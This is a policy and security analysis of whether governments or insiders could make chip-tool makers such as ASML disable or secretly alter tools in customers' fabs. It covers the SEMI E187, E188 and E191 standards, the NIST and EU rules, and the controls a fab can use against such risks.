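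The Nexperia case is good evidence that the Dutch government can quickly take control of important decisions at a chip company without first winning in court, but it does little to show that the government could make ASML shut down a customer's tools. Karremans blocked actions by Nexperia to keep goods available. An order to disable machines in Taiwan would require ASML to act, and would make goods less available. A lawyer might argue that the order protected Dutch security in some other way, but this would stretch the law well beyond its use in the Nexperia case.

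A government that considered disabling tools would also have to expect retaliation. The Dutch faced retaliation over a much milder measure and gave it up within two months.

### Could a government order a tool maker to disable a tool?

Neither version of the MATCH Act would require toolmakers to disable installed tools. A ban on servicing could make disabling them harder, because fabs that lost support would probably disconnect their tools. The government would also need to exempt the stop command or update from the ban.

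A government might achieve the same result less directly by attaching conditions to a licence, as the Commerce Department can do. The department could, in theory, allow ASML to service a restricted tool only if it also installed software that stopped the tool from printing advanced chips. This is speculation, and a fab that knew about the condition could refuse the service. But ASML would have a commercial reason to accept the condition, which it would not have with a simple order.

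In an emergency, the US president has broader powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to "direct and compel" certain dealings in property that foreigners have an interest in. A government lawyer could argue that this covers an American company's remote access to a tool in a foreign fab. The company could reply that Congress wrote the law to control transactions, not to force engineers to commit sabotage. There appears to be no public ruling on the question.

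The closest American precedent is a 2016 court order, obtained by the FBI, telling Apple to write software that would help investigators unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. Shortly before that, a judge in New York had rejected a similar request. The dispute left open how far a court can make a company write code that weakens its own product's security, even for a single device in the United States. An order to shut down hundreds of working tools in another country would require much more of a company.

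There is no clear public answer in Dutch or Japanese law either. The Dutch official statements discussed here concern exports and servicing, not compelled shutdowns. Bloomberg reported that ASML privately told the Dutch government it could disable its EUV machines. If that is true, it is evidence of the company's ability to disable them, but not of the government's legal power to order it. ASML might also cooperate voluntarily. If Taiwan were invaded, ASML, TSMC and the governments involved could all want the machines to stop, and the limits on what governments can order would then matter less.

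An order to alter chips secretly would be even harder to justify. The fab's owner might consent to an open shutdown, but could not consent to a secret alteration, which would work only if the fab did not know about it. The altered chips could harm anyone who later bought them, including people in the tool maker's own country. Without a special legal power, an employee who carried out the order could be committing a crime. US computer-crime law has an exception for authorised intelligence activity, but it is unclear whether this would protect a private company that sabotaged its customer's products.

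The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no government has issued an order of this kind, because such an order would almost certainly be classified. Governments have also tampered with exported equipment without compelling a company to help. In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades the company sold rigged machines to other governments. Secretly buying a large listed company such as ASML would be far harder, but an intelligence service could still recruit a few of its employees.

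## What security standards and fab controls cover

A fab chooses which tools to accept and which connections to open, whatever a government can order a tool maker to do. Since 2022, the chip industry has had its own standards to guide those choices. The three most relevant, all issued by SEMI, are E187 for new tools, E188 for keeping malware out during delivery and service, and E191 for reporting a tool's security status. TSMC began the work behind E187 with SEMI in 2018, the year WannaCry stopped its fabs. The standards protect best against that kind of accident, in which ordinary malware reaches a poorly protected computer, and least against harmful code from the tool maker itself.

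### What a new tool must have under E187

SEMI's E187 standard, published in January 2022, sets 12 requirements that a tool maker must meet before shipping a tool. *SEMI E187スタンダード 概要と実施例の紹介* (金田, 2025), a presentation to a working group of Japan's economy ministry, lists the evidence needed to pass each one.

| No. | Requirement | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported operating system | At least a year left before support ends |
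| 2 | Patching instructions | A written procedure for installing the latest security patches |
| 3 | Secure communication | Proof that the tool does not use unencrypted protocols such as HTTP, FTP or telnet |
| 4 | Network documentation | A diagram, a list of protocols and ports with their purposes, and a maintenance procedure |
| 5 | Vulnerability scan | No known flaw with a severity score of 9.0 or more out of 10 |
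| 6 | Malware scan | No malware found, and a record of the scanner, its version and what it covered |
| 7 | Malware protection | Proof that the tool works with a compatible protection product |
| 8 | Hardening | A list of all active ports, utilities and services, with unused ones switched off |
| 9 | Authentication | Separate accounts and passwords for roles such as operator, maintenance worker and process engineer |
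| 10 | Access rights | Limits on what each user can do |
| 11 | Security log | A procedure that lets authorised users read it |
| 12 | Log contents | The type of event, a description, the user account and the time |

Some of these tests are strict. A tool maker must explain why the tool needs each active service, and can't simply say that Windows turns it on by default. Other tests are lenient. A tool that may run for decades can pass with only a year of operating-system support left.

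The limit on known flaws is also fairly loose. The US National Vulnerability Database rates the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited as "high", meaning a score below 9.0, so a tool with that flaw could pass the vulnerability scan. The tool that infected TSMC in 2018 would probably still have failed, because the malware scan should have found the worm.

E187 applies only to computers running Windows or Linux. *Understanding the Relationship Between SEMI E187 and ISA/IEC 62443*, by the industrial-security alliance ISAGCA, notes that the standard leaves out programmable logic controllers, the small computers that directly operate equipment such as valves and motors. Someone could alter a process by changing a controller's program without affecting anything tested under E187. The standard also has no requirements for the tool maker's staff, premises or component suppliers.

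The accounts and logs give a fab some protection against a tool maker's engineers by limiting what they can see or change and helping the fab work out who did what. But the tool maker writes the software that enforces those limits and keeps the logs.

### Malware checks after delivery, and what a tool reports

E188, which followed in February 2022, covers later stages of a tool's life, including installation, upgrades, support and restoration, such as replacing a hard drive (SEMI, 2022). It also applies to programmable logic controllers, so it fills part of the gap in E187.

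Before shipping a tool, the supplier must scan it for malware. According to Amano, in *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*, the supplier must also scan the devices its engineers use for maintenance, which matters because engineers may use the same laptop at several fabs. The supplier then hardens the computers using recognised security guides, reports known vulnerabilities and documents the network settings. Kontron AIS's *Specification for Malware Free Equipment Integration* adds that this includes listing every port and closing unused connections.

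These checks show only that a malware scanner found nothing, so malware could still be present. The scanner would detect WannaCry, but probably not an instruction to raise the light dose by 1%.

E191, published in October 2024, makes it easier to find old software. SEMI says the first version covers each supplier-provided computer that connects to the factory network. For each one, the tool reports an identifier and the operating system's maker, name, version and build number. It can send this in SECS-II, a message format fabs already use. When a new worm appears, a fab could search these reports for vulnerable computers instead of inspecting thousands of tools.

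The reports exclude computers on the tool's internal network. They also identify the operating system but not the tool's control program, so they would not reveal a harmful change to that program. An intruder who controlled the reporting computer might be able to make it send false information.

### Who demands compliance, and how many tools are older

SEMI's standards are voluntary, so they bind a tool maker mainly when a customer puts them in a contract. TSMC did this with E187 in 2023 and checks that suppliers comply before it brings in new equipment. Few tool makers could do without TSMC as a customer, so E187 probably has more force than its voluntary status suggests. The other two standards may have less commercial force. 金田 said in June 2025 that E187 was the one chipmakers had asked for.

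Taiwan's government has added a certificate. Under the Administration for Digital Industries' *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026), an accredited laboratory tests the tool and a separate body decides whether to certify it for three years. The people who assess the test reports need a degree, at least a year of relevant experience and six hours of cybersecurity courses. They check evidence against the standard and are not expected to search millions of lines of code for a hidden lock.

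In TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers*, digital minister Lin Yi-jing said the government requires suppliers throughout the industry to meet security standards. He wants to stop hackers from breaking into a small supplier and using it to reach TSMC.

TSMC's rule covers new equipment, and no public count exists of the working tools that predate it. The number must be large, because TSMC alone had installed tens of thousands of tools by 2018. If a chipmaker had bought the same number of tools every year for 20 years and kept them all, those bought from 2023 to 2026 would make up a fifth of them. The share of new tools would be much higher in a newly built fab and lower in an old one.

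SEMI's proposed *Revision to E187-0122 Specification for Cybersecurity of Fab Equipment* (2024) would extend E187 to more kinds of computer inside the tool, changes to application software, and the design of gateways for secure access. It would also cover Wi-Fi and 5G connections built into tools, which a fab might not otherwise know about. The committee aimed to approve the revision by the end of 2025. The rules on software changes would bring E187 closer to addressing harmful updates, but how much closer depends on whether they let the fab examine a change or only require the tool maker to document it.

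### The NIST profile and European law

In February 2025, the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft of broader advice for the whole industry, *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025). Staff from ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Intel helped write it. NIST's web page for the project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describes the profile as voluntary and still in development.

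The draft helps companies prioritize security work based on whether they want to protect people, production, chip quality or confidential information. Lynn and colleagues warn that attackers could alter manufacturing processes, and that companies often cannot patch older systems. But the draft concentrates on keeping fabs running and protecting their designs. It defers records of a chip's origin, which could help trace tampering, to a later version.

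Two European laws go further because they are compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts that companies sell in the EU, which include chipmaking tools. The law, as adopted in 2024, has two main dates:

- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. This includes products they have already sold.
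- From 11 December 2027, new products must meet the act's security requirements. Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years.

Five years is an improvement on the one year in E187, but short compared with the life of a tool. The act would apply to an American etch tool sold to Intel's fab in Ireland, but not to a Dutch lithography tool exported to Taiwan. Fabs in Taiwan might still benefit, because a tool maker would have little reason to maintain a less secure version of the same software for them.

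NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, requires medium-sized and large companies in certain industries, including machinery manufacturing, to manage security risks to their own networks and report serious incidents. For ASML, those networks would include the systems its engineers use to support customers worldwide. EU countries had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law. The Netherlands missed that deadline, and its bill was still before parliament at the end of 2025.

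Both laws should make a tool maker harder to hack and less able to keep an attack secret. They don't give a fab the right to read the tool maker's source code.

### Controls inside the fab

A fab has its own controls to limit what a tool maker can do. The table shows how well the main ones work against each of the tool maker's four powers.

| Control | Seeing data | Withholding service | Remote disable | Alteration |
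|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Limited to permitted tools | No effect | Limits the spread | Limits the spread |
| Approving and recording sessions | Limits what engineers see | No effect | Helps to stop or trace commands | Helps to stop or trace changes |
| Scanning files | Little effect | No effect | Blocks known malware | Blocks known malware |
| Trying updates on one tool first | No effect | No effect | Catches an immediate failure | Catches large changes |
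| Saving older software | No effect | Helps with some repairs | Can undo some shutdowns | Can stop further damage |
| Cutting the link | Stops live data | No effect | Stops live commands | Stops live changes |

**Separate networks** divide a fab's systems into areas with firewalls between them, as METI recommends in its guidelines for chip factories. If the fab allows ASML to reach only ASML's tools, an intruder in ASML's support network cannot go straight from a scanner to an etch tool. Without these divisions, one infected tool can stop many others, as happened at TSMC in 2018. Separation still doesn't protect the tools a vendor is allowed to reach.

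Approval works best when the request is specific. Someone watching the session can check that it stays within "diagnose the stage fault and change nothing", but "optimise performance" could cover almost anything. A recording also helps if the fab keeps it where the tool maker cannot edit it. If yield falls three weeks later, engineers can then compare the date of the drop with the date of every remote change.

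A more basic weakness of file scanning is that it can miss harmful code that a dishonest employee at the tool maker adds before the company signs an update. Tool makers can attach a digital signature to an update, using a secret key that only they should have. The tool uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the tool maker and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The signature doesn't show that the code is safe, so the employee's update could pass both this check and a malware scan.

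This has happened in other industries. In December 2020, the security company FireEye found that intruders had put a backdoor into a network-management program made by SolarWinds, an American software company. SolarWinds signed the program without noticing the backdoor and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The harmful code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the intruders.

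That delay also shows a limit of trial updates. A fab that tests an update on one tool for a week would find an immediate shutdown, but not one set for next year. Moving the tool's clock forward during the trial could reveal a simple timer, but it would not reveal code that waits for a particular recipe or signal.

A trial can detect an alteration if the fab compares enough wafers. Suppose that yield normally varies between wafers with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that an update lowers it by half a point. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wafers needed from each tool is:

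2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 250

The fab would therefore need about 250 wafers from the updated tool and another 250 from an unchanged one. An EUV tool that processes 220 wafers an hour could expose 250 in little more than an hour, but the fab would not know their yield until it had finished them, which can take months. Earlier electrical tests would produce results sooner but might not detect the same fault. The yield figures are invented, but they show why a short trial is much better at finding a broken tool than a slightly worse one.

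**Saved software** lets a fab go back to a version that worked. The fab should keep a copy of the software and the calibration data where the tool maker cannot reach them over the network. It also needs to practise restoring a tool, but Lynn and colleagues note that fabs have few opportunities to stop production for such tests. Going back to an older version may bring back old security flaws.

Cutting the link is the quickest response to a suspicious session. It works only if the fab knows about every connection, including any mobile modem inside the tool. It also stops remote help, which the fab may need urgently during an attack. If any tool has a lock that activates when it loses contact with its maker, cutting the link could trigger that too.

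None of these measures replaces the spare parts and trained staff that a fab needs if its tool maker withholds service.

### One shared gateway or a hundred separate connections

A fab that lets many tool makers connect can give each its own route or send them all through one gateway. With a hundred separate routes, the fab must check a hundred sets of passwords, software and contracts. A single gateway, like the one Intel is introducing, needs only one set of rules and records, and makes it easier to notice one person trying to reach several makers' tools.

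However, a break-in at the gateway can expose far more than one at a separate connection. If each of 100 separate connections independently has a 0.5% annual chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. A gateway with a 1% annual chance would still have break-ins much less often.

But if each maker supplies the same number of tools, a break-in on one separate connection exposes only 1% of them, while one at the gateway could expose them all. On average, break-ins would expose 0.5% of the tools per year with separate connections and 1% with the gateway. The gateway is better on this measure only if its yearly risk of a break-in is below 0.5%, which may well be the case because a fab can protect one entrance much more carefully than a hundred.

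This calculation treats the gateway as the only way in. An attacker could also break into a tool maker's network and connect through the gateway posing as one of its engineers. A well-designed gateway would make that harder, because the attacker would still need the fab's approval.

The larger concern is a break-in at a gateway company such as PDF Solutions, whose secureWISE gateway reaches nearly every large fab. An attacker could then get to many makers' tools in many fabs, whereas a break-in at one tool maker could reach its customers but not other makers' tools.

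If the US government ordered this American company to stop serving a fab, Dutch and Japanese tool makers might lose their remote connection to the fab, even if their own governments still allowed them to service it. The tool makers could set up another connection or send engineers, so this would be less damaging than losing their help entirely.

A fab can keep many of a gateway's advantages without trusting it completely. It can put its own firewall between the gateway and the tools, with rules that the gateway company cannot change, and store a second copy of the records elsewhere. It can also prepare an emergency route for each essential tool maker and keep it closed until needed. A single gateway with these protections is probably safer for a fab than a hundred unevenly managed connections, but it is less clear that the industry is safer when most fabs choose the same gateway.

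### How an honest tool maker could become a threat

A tool maker can follow every rule and still have an intruder on its network or a dishonest employee. *Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, July 2026), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, assesses Chinese interference in the Dutch chip, shipping and aerospace industries. It rates the risk to the chip industry as very high, above the risks to the other two. The Dutch foreign ministry funded the research network that published the study, but Girardi and Horan are responsible for its conclusions.

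Outsiders and insiders have both stolen valuable information from semiconductor companies. Hackers linked to China had access to the Dutch chipmaker NXP between 2017 and 2020 and stole chip designs. A former ASML employee accused of taking company secrets went to work for Huawei. Other former ASML employees founded XTAL, and ASML accused them of stealing source code before they left. ASML later won $845 million in damages.

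The XTAL case is weaker evidence of state interference than the study suggests, because ASML said in 2019 that it had not been the victim of a national conspiracy. The case is still good evidence that employees can take a tool maker's code. Someone with a copy could look for flaws in it or learn how to make a harmful change that fits with the rest of the program.

But stealing code is much easier than secretly changing it, because a thief needs to copy a file only once, while a saboteur must get the change past other programmers and the company's tests, and then the fab's own trial. Girardi and Horan mainly expect theft and economic pressure. They mention cyber sabotage as a possible cause of disruption but do not describe anyone tampering with tools in customers' fabs. Their study therefore supports the claim that a tool maker can be infiltrated, but provides little evidence about how likely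 an intruder would be to use that access against a fab.

The NXP case is worrying because the hackers went undetected for more than two years. With that much time in a tool maker's network, an intruder might learn how the company builds and signs its updates. Girardi and Horan consider clean rooms and secret algorithms relatively well protected but think suppliers, subcontractors and university partners are much more exposed. An attacker could start with one of these and work inwards.

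One recommendation is to check employees more thoroughly if they have access to a company's most valuable technology. The standard Dutch certificate of conduct does not cover conduct outside the Netherlands or the EU. The checks would have to consider risks such as debt and blackmail, because Dutch law forbids employers from screening people solely because of their ethnicity.

Chipmakers already ask suppliers to fill in security questionnaires and undergo outside vulnerability scans, according to Manufacturing Dive. These can reveal an unpatched server but not an engineer who has agreed to help a foreign government. A fab could also require a tool maker to have two people approve every code change and to divide control of the signing key between them. A single dishonest employee could then get a harmful update released only if the second person approved it without reading it carefully.
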